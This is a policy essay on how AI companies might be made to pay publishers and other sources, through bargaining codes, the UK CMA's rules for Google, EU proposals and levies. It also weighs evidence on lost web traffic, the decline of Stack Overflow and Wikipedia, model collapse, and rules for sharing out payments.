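Agreeing that creators should be paid is easier than choosing between a licence, a levy on access and a charge on output. Cornelißen reports that the Commission plans a legislative package for the second quarter of 2027 that touches on copyright. The Parliament and the member states would then have to negotiate the text, so AI companies are unlikely to owe a European levy before 2028.

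## Bargaining codes applied to AI companies

A European levy is unlikely before 2028, but legislators could extend existing bargaining codes to AI companies. The codes could work for pages that an AI system fetches to answer questions, especially when a search engine fetches them. They would do much less for training, because a developer can leave a source out of its next model's training data without anyone noticing.

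### What governments and parliaments have proposed

Australia left AI companies out of the levy it passed in August 2026, as AdNews reported before the vote. OpenAI therefore owes nothing under the levy for ChatGPT, however many Australians use it for news. The government has dealt with AI training through copyright law. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining and asked an advisory group to consider a paid collective licence.

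The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), whose members are national parliamentarians from 46 countries, made the clearest call for a code. Its resolution *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*, adopted on 23 April 2026, asked member states to introduce compulsory final-offer arbitration. Either side could apply to a ministry if the other refused to negotiate or talks stalled. The resolution does not bind any government.

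The idea comes from Denmark, which adapted it from Australia. *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment* (Jensen, 2026), the Danish politician's report behind the resolution, describes the procedure. The culture minister appoints an arbitrator and, if the case is important enough, two experts. The arbitrator must choose one side's proposal in full, after weighing what the content is worth to the platform, what it cost to produce, and the effects on society and competition. The winner can enforce the decision. Unlike in Australia, no minister has to designate the company first, so a government cannot merely threaten to do so.

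The European Parliament took a different approach in its March resolution, passed by 460 votes to 71. According to its *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), MEPs asked the Commission to propose ways of making AI providers compensate press outlets if the providers "demonstrably divert traffic and revenue" from them. This would compensate a newspaper for the readers it loses, regardless of what its articles earn the AI company. The newspaper would have to prove the loss, but the AI company holds most of the evidence.

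### Why publishers could not refuse Google

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to gather pages for its search results and its AI features. A publisher that blocks Googlebot disappears from Google's search results. A separate setting, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse to have its pages used to train Google's Gemini models or as a source for their answers outside search. Until 2026, there was no similar setting for AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results, or AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. To keep its text out of the summaries, a site also had to give up the extracts that encourage people to click on its ordinary results.

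Google makes inclusion in its AI summaries a condition of appearing in search, which competition lawyers call a tie. Suppose search brings a newspaper £10 million a year and AI summaries cost it £1 million of that in lost visits. If the newspaper can refuse the summaries only by leaving search, it will accept them without payment. If it can refuse them separately, it has a reason to ask for at least £1 million.

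The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tried to break the tie. It had designated Google in October 2025 as having "strategic market status" in search, which allowed it to impose rules on the company. Most of the first set, published on 3 June 2026, took effect on 3 December. Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must:

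- let any website withhold its pages from training and grounding, both in search and in products such as the Gemini assistant;
- let publishers withhold whole sections of a site from AI answers in search, and single pages from March 2027;
- not demote a site in ordinary results for opting out, or obtain its pages from someone else instead;
- show publishers how users engage with their pages in AI answers;
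- credit sources clearly and give users a way to reach them.

The rules apply to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is.

### Google's reply

Google announced its own opt-out on the same day. *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes a switch that keeps a site out of AI answers in search without affecting its position elsewhere. Google says AI answers help people find websites and include prominent links. It also disputes evidence that they reduce visits to publishers' sites, and told Computer Weekly that one study used an unrepresentative set of searches.

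The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) records that Google had opposed several details. Google argued that page-level controls would require more crawling and give users inconsistent answers. The CMA saw no evidence of extra crawling. Google also warned that if publishers could refuse training but accept grounding for AI products outside search, they could free-ride by receiving visits from products they had not helped build. Many publishers wanted this separation, but the CMA did not require it, so a publisher can find it hard to sell the two uses to Google at separate prices.

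Many publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler and check their own records. The CMA thought this would work about as well as improved controls but cost considerably more.

The larger weakness is that the rules don't require payment. Google says a site that opts out gets no visits from AI answers. The newspaper in the example would recover little of its lost £1 million by opting out alone, because Google could still put a summary of its rivals' reporting above the results. Publishers gain real leverage only if many opt out together, and joint bargaining raises a competition-law problem.

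The CMA has left payment for later. Its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told a House of Lords committee in July that the CMA was ready to work on payment for content if the controls did not secure "a fair exchange of value". The 2024 Act behind the rules allows final-offer arbitration as a last resort, after a company has broken a duty to offer fair payment terms and other enforcement has failed. Britain therefore already has a form of bargaining code that could apply to Google's AI answers, but the CMA has not yet imposed the payment duty on which arbitration depends.

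### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened a formal case on 9 December 2025 to examine whether Google abused its dominance by using publishers' pages in AI Overviews and AI Mode without proper payment or a real chance to refuse. The case also covers YouTube. To upload videos there, creators must let Google train models on them without payment, while YouTube's rules stop rival developers from training on the same videos.

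In the summer of 2026 the Commission asked publishers whether Google's new opt-out was useful, with replies due by 28 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*). Five French publishers' groups then added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. A fine could reach 10 per cent of Google's worldwide revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for the summaries (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). That authority has already fined Google over its use of press content, partly because of Bard, Gemini's predecessor.

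A fine would bring publishers nothing. They need the case to produce an order that lets them refuse or makes Google negotiate, as the French authority's order did in 2020.

### Designing a code for an AI company

Australia's code rested on publishers' dependence on the platforms for readers. That reasoning fits Google's AI answers well, but not a company that runs only a chatbot, since a newspaper that blocks OpenAI's crawlers loses few readers. The newspaper's bargaining position is weak because OpenAI can train without permission and can replace any one newspaper with another. A code for chatbots would need to designate companies on those grounds, or cover every company above a certain size, as Canada's law does.

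Covering only Google also has a drawback. The International Centre for Law and Economics, a research group, told the CMA that Google would need publishers' consent for grounding, while other AI developers would only have to follow ordinary copyright law. The CMA answered that its rules address Google's power in search. That power is a good reason to end the tie, but a weaker reason to make Google alone pay for a use that its competitors also make.

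Legislators would also have to define which uses an AI code covers. Australia's code counted even a link as a use of news. An AI code could likewise count any answer that relies on an article, including one that repeats only the facts. This would reward the investigative reporting that copyright protects least, but it would also bring publishers close to owning facts.

Existing codes cover only news publishers, while models also learn from forums, encyclopedias and photographs. The CMA's rules protect anyone who puts material on the web, but it is much easier to give millions of sites the right to refuse than to include them all in negotiations. Most sites could bargain only through a collective.

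Each side would then need data to base its offer on. The CMA expects Google to report how often users saw and clicked on a publisher's pages in AI answers, and to label the visits that came from them. A publisher can use this to work out what those visits are worth, but not what Google earned from the answers, which it would also need to know. Google resisted more disclosure, arguing that it would reveal how its products work, and the CMA let it withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm its business.

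Training requires different information, such as which works a developer used and how often it repeated them. The Assembly wants developers to disclose their training data, and it wants a legal presumption, like the European Parliament's, against those that do not. If the data remains unavailable, it wants an independent valuation to set the payment.

An arbitrator would have reasonable evidence on grounding from the AI company's records and from agreements that pay by use, such as Amazon's with Reach. AI answers also send publishers fewer readers than links do, so the arbitrator would subtract less for the benefit to the publisher.

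For training, the panel would have to choose between marginal and collective value, and final-offer arbitration is poorly suited to that choice. Suppose the two sides think a fair price for an archive could be anything from €100,000, close to its marginal value, to €20 million, its share of the collective value, with every figure equally likely. By the same arithmetic as in the Australian example, the developer's best offer is €100,000 and the publisher's best claim is €20 million, and each has an even chance of winning. The panel would still reach a decision, but it would depend mostly on which theory of value the panel preferred. A legislature could narrow the range by writing the measure of value into the law.

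### Leaving a source out of training

A company's ability to withdraw limits how much money a bargaining code can raise, as Canada found when Meta blocked news there. How much this limits a code for AI companies depends on how they use the content and on who is harmed when they withdraw.

| Withdrawal | Who notices | Loss to the company | Loss to the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social network blocks news | Users and publishers | Small, judging by Meta in Canada | Large |
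| Developer omits one source from its next model | Probably nobody | Close to nothing | No readers, but no payment |
| Chatbot stops fetching one newspaper | The newspaper, and some users | Small if others report the same events | Few readers |
| Chatbot stops fetching all news | Most users who ask about current events | Possibly large | Few readers |
| Search engine leaves news out of its AI answers | Users and publishers | Uncertain, since ordinary results remain | Possibly none, since clicks may return |

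If an arbitrator awards more for an archive than the archive would add to the profits from a developer's next model, the developer will leave it out of the training data. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did so, because the new model may have been trained on copies of the same stories from other sites.

The old model also keeps what it learned. Google told the CMA that it could not remove pages already used to fine-tune its search models, and the CMA did not ask it to. Google may also still use open-source datasets that contain pages whose owners have opted out. A developer can also train a new model partly on text that an older one generated, which could pass on some of what the older model learned from a newspaper without copying its articles again.

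A rule like Australia's against singling out publishers would force a developer to choose between all of a country's news and none of it. Withdrawing would then hurt a developer more, especially one training a model from scratch in a language with few other sources, such as Norwegian. An English-language developer would lose less, because it could replace Australian newspapers with British and American ones. Enforcing the rule would also require an auditor to inspect the training data.

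A stronger design would charge developers for selling any model that had ever trained on the work, so they could avoid the charge only by retiring the model. But if nearly every model has trained on nearly everything, this would amount to a levy on model sales plus arbitration, and a levy alone would be simpler.

### Leaving a source out of live answers

Publishers have more bargaining power over grounding than over training. A chatbot that stops fetching news will answer questions about yesterday's election badly, and its users can switch to a competitor that answers them well. Suppose a chatbot earns €200 million a year in one country and would lose 5 per cent of that without the national press. A code could then raise up to €10 million a year for all publishers together. Dropping a single newspaper might cost the chatbot's owner only €100,000, because other papers cover most of the same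 events.

The rule against singling out publishers matters more when chatbots cite news than in training. It is also easier to enforce, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same questions before and after a dispute and see which sources it cites. In Britain, the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) already obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. A company facing a national code can still use foreign outlets instead. These rarely cover local news, such as a town council in Queensland, but few users ask about it.

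Unlike a chatbot, Google can switch off AI answers for news and still show links. Its experiment in eight countries removed news from ordinary search results, so it does not show what switching off AI answers would cost. Publishers could welcome the change, since readers who no longer find a summary may click on an article. Meta's threat worked in Canada because publishers depended on the service it took away. If Google withdrew only its summaries, publishers would keep the links they depend on, provided regulators stopped Google from demoting those links.

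Jensen thought it essential to stop online services from escaping payment by blocking news, and suggested requiring them to carry it or to contribute to culture in another way. The Assembly's resolution includes neither measure. Three weeks later, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a platform that does not use press publications cannot be required to pay under the press publishers' right. A duty to carry news and pay for it would be hard to reconcile with that ruling in the EU. For a chatbot, such a duty would also involve the state in deciding which sources an answer draws on.

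## Whether payment would sustain the sources that models use

Codes, licences and levies can all move money from AI companies to the people whose work they use. The case for doing this often rests on a prediction as well as on fairness. The prediction is that AI answers will replace the website visits that fund the work, so sources will produce less or close their pages to crawlers, and later models will learn from worse data. Payment is supposed to prevent this by replacing the lost income. There is good evidence that AI answers reduce visits, but much less that sources produce less as a result. The prediction about later models holds only for some kinds of data.

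### Clicks lost to AI summaries

The strongest evidence on visits comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans who searched with Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks in January and February 2026. For one group the extension did nothing else. For a second it also removed Google's AI summaries and moved the ordinary results up. A third group had to use Google's AI Mode.

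Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results, against 0.61 for people whose extension hid it. Agarwal (2026) later revised this fall from 38 to 39.8 per cent. The two groups clicked equally often on searches that triggered no summary, so the summaries probably caused the difference. The summaries did not change how often people searched, so websites received about ten fewer visits per hundred searches. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

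The experiment did not cover phones, and its participants were people who take paid surveys. Many of those assigned to AI Mode dropped out or found ways around the extension. Those who kept using AI Mode clicked on far fewer publishers' links, but they may have been unusually fond of AI.

An earlier observational study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), found similar results. Users clicked on a result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. Only 1 per cent of visits to a page with a summary led to a click on a source the summary cited. The experiment suggests that summaries cause most of this gap, although Google tends to show them for questions that a few sentences can answer, and such searches may always have produced fewer clicks.

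Google argues that the remaining clicks are of higher quality. A publisher that loses 39.8 per cent of its visits would need each remaining visit to be worth about 66 per cent more to make up the loss.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Google made AI search summaries standard for American users in May 2024 but did not begin to do so in the European Union until 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the delay to compare visits from search engines to 499,927 English Wikipedia articles with those to the German versions.

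| Average monthly search visits per article | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4,222 | 624 |
| May to December 2024 | 3,559 | 557 |
| Change | −15.7% | −10.8% |

The English articles kept 84.3 per cent of their visits and the German ones 89.2 per cent. The first figure is 94.5 per cent of the second, so English articles received about 5.5 per cent fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. The same comparison with French gives 4.8 per cent. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan put the loss at about 100 million visits a month. The German fall was about two-thirds as large as the English one, and Google's summaries cannot explain it. The season and other AI tools may each account for some of it.

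The 5 per cent fall is an average that includes many readers who never saw an AI summary, since only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole effect came from American readers, their search visits fell by 12 to 14 per cent. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the measure of referrals behind these figures.

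The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia were about 8 per cent lower than a year earlier, and attributed the decline to generative AI and search summaries (Pew Research Center). In its draft annual plan in April 2026, the foundation described the falls in page views and Google referrals as a structural shift (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026).

But part of the decline began before ChatGPT. Henner (2026), a former chair of the Foundation's board, calculates in a personal essay, *Wikipedia at 25*, that yearly page views fell by 9 per cent between 2016 and 2025 while the number of internet users rose by 83 per cent. New registrations fell by 36 per cent, from 317,000 to 202,000 a month. He thinks that younger people have moved away from reading encyclopedia articles and that AI is speeding this up.

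Wikipedia carries no advertising but still needs visitors, according to Henner, because they see the appeals for donations, some of them correct a mistake and become editors, and editors keep writing partly because people read their work. So far, its output has not fallen. Total edits rose by 37 per cent over the same period, and Henner considers the encyclopedia better than ever, but he worries that fewer people now do more of the work.

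### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Contributions have fallen furthest on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The first well-known study found that activity dropped by 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) recalls. That fall now looks small. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, published these counts from the site's own database:

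| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Poleg stresses in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that programmers were already asking fewer questions before ChatGPT. Newcomers had long complained of hostile moderation, and a moderators' strike disrupted the site in 2023. The number of questions fell by about 8 per cent a year between 2016 and 2022, and by 15 per cent a year in the last two of those years. Programmers would have asked 1.05 million questions in 2025 if the slower decline had continued, or 820,000 if the faster one had, but they asked about 109,000. The older trends therefore explain between a quarter and two-fifths of the fall since 2022, and AI is the most likely cause of most of the rest.

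AI is a better explanation for the fall in questions on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for blockchain developers, than for the loss of expert answerers. Questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, but the most experienced members' share of accepted answers had already dropped from 53.5 per cent in 2020 to 10.9 per cent in 2022, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026).

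Other communities have not clearly declined. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) estimates that posts asking for information rose by 5.1 per cent relative to other communities, with a margin of error that includes a fall of up to 3.4 per cent. Other researchers have found a fall of about 8 per cent in Reddit's advice communities, so the result may depend on which communities a study counts.

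The decline also depends on the kind of question. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Between the period before ChatGPT and three years later, basic questions fell from a third of the total to about 7 per cent, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. The easy questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, which models had seen most often in their training data. Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists.

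Stack Overflow received about 111,000 questions a month in 2022 and 3,314 in December 2025. If the Python shares hold for the whole site, advanced questions rose as a share of the total but fell in number, from about 17,000 a month to 1,800. Losing nine in ten hard questions matters more than losing questions that the site has already answered, which does little harm.

### Newsrooms and closed pages

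Researchers have not found a fall in news production that they can attribute to AI. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, tracked job advertisements at American publishers and found no drop in editorial hiring relative to other roles. Publishers did not publish more text, but they added more images and interactive features, which are harder for chatbots to replace. The analysis stops in May 2024, when Google launched its AI summaries in the United States, so it misses most of the period in which AI has reduced visits to publishers' sites.

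Evidence since then comes mostly from single companies. Business Insider cut 21 per cent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025 (UCLA Anderson Review), though the fall began before ChatGPT existed. Bauer, a German media group, closed a digital subsidiary with 160 jobs and named Google's summaries as one of three causes. Overfishing.org, a non-commercial reference site, shut down after 21 years. These cases show that losing visits can lead publishers to stop producing work, but they don't show how often AI is the reason.

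Many sources have kept publishing and asked AI crawlers to stay away. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 websites that supplied text to three large training collections. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of text from sites that restricted AI crawlers rose from almost none to 5 per cent, and to over a quarter among the most actively maintained sites. By late summer 2025, 10.6 per cent of the million most popular websites blocked OpenAI's training crawler completely, as did 25.2 per cent of the top thousand (*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025)). Only about 6 per cent blocked the crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic send when a user asks a question.

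Blocking of AI crawlers seems to have slowed since the first rush, and a small but growing number of sites invite them, according to research that *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reviews. One reason may be that blocking reduces publishers' readership. About 75 per cent of the largest publishers in Zhao and Berman's data blocked AI crawlers, and their weekly visits fell about 7 per cent within six weeks, compared with publishers that had not blocked them. The main sample has only 30 newspapers, and the drop was surprisingly fast given that chatbots sent publishers few readers at the time. Some publishers later removed their blocks.

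Reputable news sites restrict AI crawlers more often than sites that spread misinformation do (*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025)). The text that remains open could therefore become less reliable, although leaving out sites that block crawlers barely changed the scores of the small models that Fan and colleagues trained.

### When model output can replace new sources

Developers who run short of human text can train on synthetic data, which is text that models have written. Whether this harms later models depends on how developers use it.

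Suppose that one document in a thousand in a collection discusses a rare disease, and that a model trained on the collection covers each topic in the same proportion as its training data. If the developer has the model write 1,000 documents and trains the next model on those alone, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case no later model in the line can learn about it. After five such generations, the chance that the disease has disappeared from the documents is 73 per cent. Common topics survive much longer. Researchers call the gradual loss of variety and accuracy model collapse.

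The result changes if the developer keeps the original documents and adds the new ones, because the disease then stays in every training set. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data, and that keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it reduces the damage. Adding does not guarantee stability, which also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains in the mix and how the training set grows, according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026).

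Checking synthetic data before use also helps. Training on selected subsets can work much better than training on unchecked synthetic data and, in some settings, better than training on the full set of human-written examples (*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026)). The method in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) generates examples that target a model's current weaknesses, has a stronger system label them, and adds them to all the data collected so far. Each round of training starts from the same base model rather than from the previous round's parameters.

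Checking synthetic data works best where someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, for example by running a program. Otherwise it can do harm. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows that a checker with only a narrow sample of real data discards good examples because they look unusual. A hospital that has seen few cases of a disease might reject accurate synthetic records of it, and its models would then lose information about the disease faster than without any checking.

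Synthetic text is now a standard part of pretraining. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on equal parts of web text and web text rewritten by another model. When the rewriting turned web pages into maths problems, the models averaged 15.3 points on twelve tests, compared with 13.8 for models trained only on the best collection of ordinary web text. A rewriting model with 1 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 27 billion, so the method takes little compute. But every rewritten passage began as a page that somebody had published, and rewriting produces more training text from those pages without adding anything that people hadn't already written down.

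The prediction that models will run out of good data is weak for general abilities such as reasoning and programming. Models became far better at programming between 2022 and 2026, while new questions on Stack Overflow nearly stopped. AI developers can also pay experts to write examples, as they already do for post-training, and train models on the questions people now ask chatbots, where the chatbots' terms allow it.

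The prediction is much stronger for new facts. A model cannot infer what a town council decided last night, and it may be unable to describe the changes in a software library's latest release unless someone documents them. Sparsely documented subjects and languages are also at risk, because there is less text to rewrite or check against. Commissioned examples and private conversations can fill some of these gaps for the company that holds them, but readers and rival developers do not have access to them. A question answered on Stack Overflow could help anyone who searched for it later, while a chatbot's answer usually helps only the person who asked and perhaps the company that runs the chatbot.

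### What payments could buy

Running Wikipedia costs the Wikimedia Foundation about $208 million a year, according to The Signpost (2026), the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells companies fast and reliable access to Wikipedia's content, earned $8.3 million in 2024–25 and cost $4.4 million to run. That left $3.9 million, enough for about a week of the Foundation's spending. In the earlier example of a 1 per cent European levy, public institutions and open projects shared €60 million. A tenth of that would cover about 3 per cent of Wikipedia's yearly cost.

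A regional newspaper with 20 journalists, each costing €70,000 a year, would spend €1.4 million a year on its newsroom. In the same example, owners and authors shared €126 million, or €1.26 for each of 100 million works. If the newspaper published 5,000 articles a year, it and its writers would get €6,300 between them. If all of the €126 million went to newsrooms, it would pay for 1,800 journalists across the European Union.

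A payment can be useful without covering the whole cost, because it only needs to replace the income lost to AI. Suppose the paper gets a million visits a month from search and earns €10 in advertising per thousand visits, or €120,000 a year. If the American experiment's figures applied to all its search traffic, summaries would reduce those visits by about 17 per cent, and the paper would lose about €20,000 a year. The levy would replace about a third of that. The calculation leaves out lost subscriptions, which could be worth more than the advertising.

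Larger sources earn more from selling data, but it is a small part of their revenue. Reddit made $36 million from data licensing in one recent quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising, according to PPC Land.

### Payment for past work and for volunteers

Payment for an archive rewards its owner but gives the owner little reason to produce more. Suppose a reporter would cost a publisher €70,000 a year and her stories would bring in €50,000. If an AI company pays the publisher €1 million for old articles, hiring her still loses €20,000 a year, so a publisher that cares only about profit will keep the money rather than hire her. A payment of €20,000 a year for each reporter employed, or for her new stories, would cover the loss and remove the financial reason not to hire her.

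A newsroom that is about to close or cannot borrow may still use a lump sum to keep reporters it would otherwise dismiss. A publisher that expects more deals for future articles also has a reason to keep writing them. In Australia, though, the hires that publishers counted used only a small part of the money the platforms paid.

Sources written by volunteers pose a different problem. An opinion piece in The Signpost describes Wikipedia's most committed contributors as working "literally not for the money" and says the work has hurt some of their careers. It proposes that the Foundation spend at least a quarter of its revenue on freeing volunteers to do more of the work they already want to do. This is one editor's view, but it fits Henner's account of editors who write because people read them. Paying for each edit would not bring those readers back, and would encourage trivial edits.

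Paying the platform does not necessarily help either. OpenAI partnered with Stack Overflow in 2024 to use its content, and the number of new questions fell by 73 per cent the following year. Programmers had turned to chatbots because they answered faster, and the deal did not change that.

Links may sometimes help volunteer communities more than money. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after Google's summaries appeared. Those summaries cite Reddit especially often, following its data-sharing agreement with Google. AI answers may help a source recruit contributors when they bring it to people's attention rather than merely repeat its content.

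### What different sharing rules reward

The rule for dividing a common fund determines what people have a reason to produce. The table divides €1 million among three invented claimants. The newspaper publishes 5,000 works a year, employs 40 writers and editors, and raises a model's test scores. The fiction publisher publishes 1,000 stories, employs 10, and does not raise the scores. The website has 94,000 machine-written pages and no staff. AI systems use the newspaper 600,000 times, the fiction publisher 300,000 times and the website 100,000 times, but the website's owner generates most of its uses himself.

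| Rule for sharing | Newspaper | Fiction publisher | Machine-written site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of works | €50,000 | €10,000 | €940,000 |
| Recorded uses | €600,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Improvement in test scores | €1,000,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Number of writers and editors | €800,000 | €200,000 | Nothing |

Payment by volume has become unworkable because text and music now cost almost nothing to generate. The streaming service Deezer says in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. If a fund paid the same amount for each new track, more than half of its money on those days would go to the people uploading AI-generated music.

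Payment by attention does better, since AI tracks make up only 1 to 3 per cent of Deezer's streams. But in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that software plays the tracks to collect royalties. Deezer now labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. Similar fraud could work on a chatbot. If each answer earned a tenth of a cent, a site owner could make $1,000 by having software ask a million questions that only his pages answered. If the AI company pays a fixed fee into a common pool, that money comes out of other publishers' shares, so the company has little reason to look for the fraud.

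If payment depended on measured usefulness, filler would earn nothing, but the choice of tests would decide which subjects earn anything. In the Norwegian experiments, newspapers raised the average score and novels lowered it. Niklaus and colleagues' best results came from text that looked like maths exercises, so a fund that used similar tests might pay for exercises and little else. The approach can usefully direct money to unusual subjects on which models have little data. But it depends on measurements that researchers cannot yet make reliably for one author, only for whole classes of works.

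Paying publishers by staff numbers, as Australia's fund does for news, gives them a direct reason to employ people, and the numbers are easy to check against payroll records. However, this method ignores the quality of the work, leaves out freelancers unless the rules count them, and offers nothing to sites run by volunteers.

### Grants, fixed shares and paid access

Grants pay for work that does not exist yet. The €60 million in the levy example could fund 4,000 grants of €15,000, or pay 60 cents for each of 100 million works. The grants would produce more new work, and a fund could steer them towards subjects that neither publishers nor models cover well, such as local courts. But a government that appoints the panel choosing the recipients could punish critical newspapers, and established organisations tend to be better at writing applications. France requires collecting societies to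 spend a quarter of the private-copying levy on culture, which is one way to run grants without a ministry choosing each project.

Open Future proposes a fixed share for libraries, archives, open projects and public broadcasters, which suits sources that cannot sell licences. The share can pay for the servers, software and staff that volunteers rely on without putting a price on each contribution. It could also support neglected languages. Henner notes that Hindi Wikipedia has 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers, so new articles there would probably add more to a model, and to its readers, than new articles in English. But politicians would set the share, and a project could keep its money while doing less.

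Paid access comes closest to rewarding continuing work, because buyers pay for what a source keeps doing. Wikipedia's text stays free for everyone, while companies pay Wikimedia Enterprise for a reliable supply of updates. Enterprise's revenue grew by 148 per cent in a year and has repaid the original investment. Henner wants to add services that check claims or rate how well sources support them. Paid access also recovers some of the cost of serving crawlers. The Foundation's donors pay for Wikipedia's servers, and bots viewed its pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, about once for every two views by people.

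Few sources can copy this. Stack Overflow also publishes under an open licence, but it now gets hardly any new questions, so it has little new material to sell. Small publishers lack the staff to run a data service, although a shared marketplace could run one for them.

### Who bears the cost

Licensing favours developers that are already large. Negotiating for a newspaper's archive takes about as much work for a start-up with €5 million in revenue as for Google, and Open Future observes that the deals so far are mostly between the largest developers and the largest rightholders. Blocking crawlers also favours established developers. *Web Crawler Restrictions* found news sites that block the popular AI crawlers except the one belonging to a company with a licence. Almost nobody blocked AI crawlers before 2023, so established developers may also hold copies of pages that a newcomer respecting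 the blocks cannot collect.

A 1 per cent revenue levy would cost the start-up €50,000 a year and let it use everything the scheme covers. Non-commercial developers need other help. Creative Commons asks the EU to widen the research exception to cover more public-interest AI and to let researchers publish the datasets they used. Each university would then not have to collect and filter the web again.

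Open models are the hardest case. Under Open Future's plan, a company that earns €10 million by selling access to an open model would owe €100,000 at a rate of 1 per cent. But if a bank downloads the same model and runs it on its own computers, nobody sells access, so nobody pays. The levy would miss more use as open models improve. Charging for the release would close this gap, but universities and volunteer groups that give their models away would have no income from which to pay. Open Future lists the treatment of open models among its unsettled questions.
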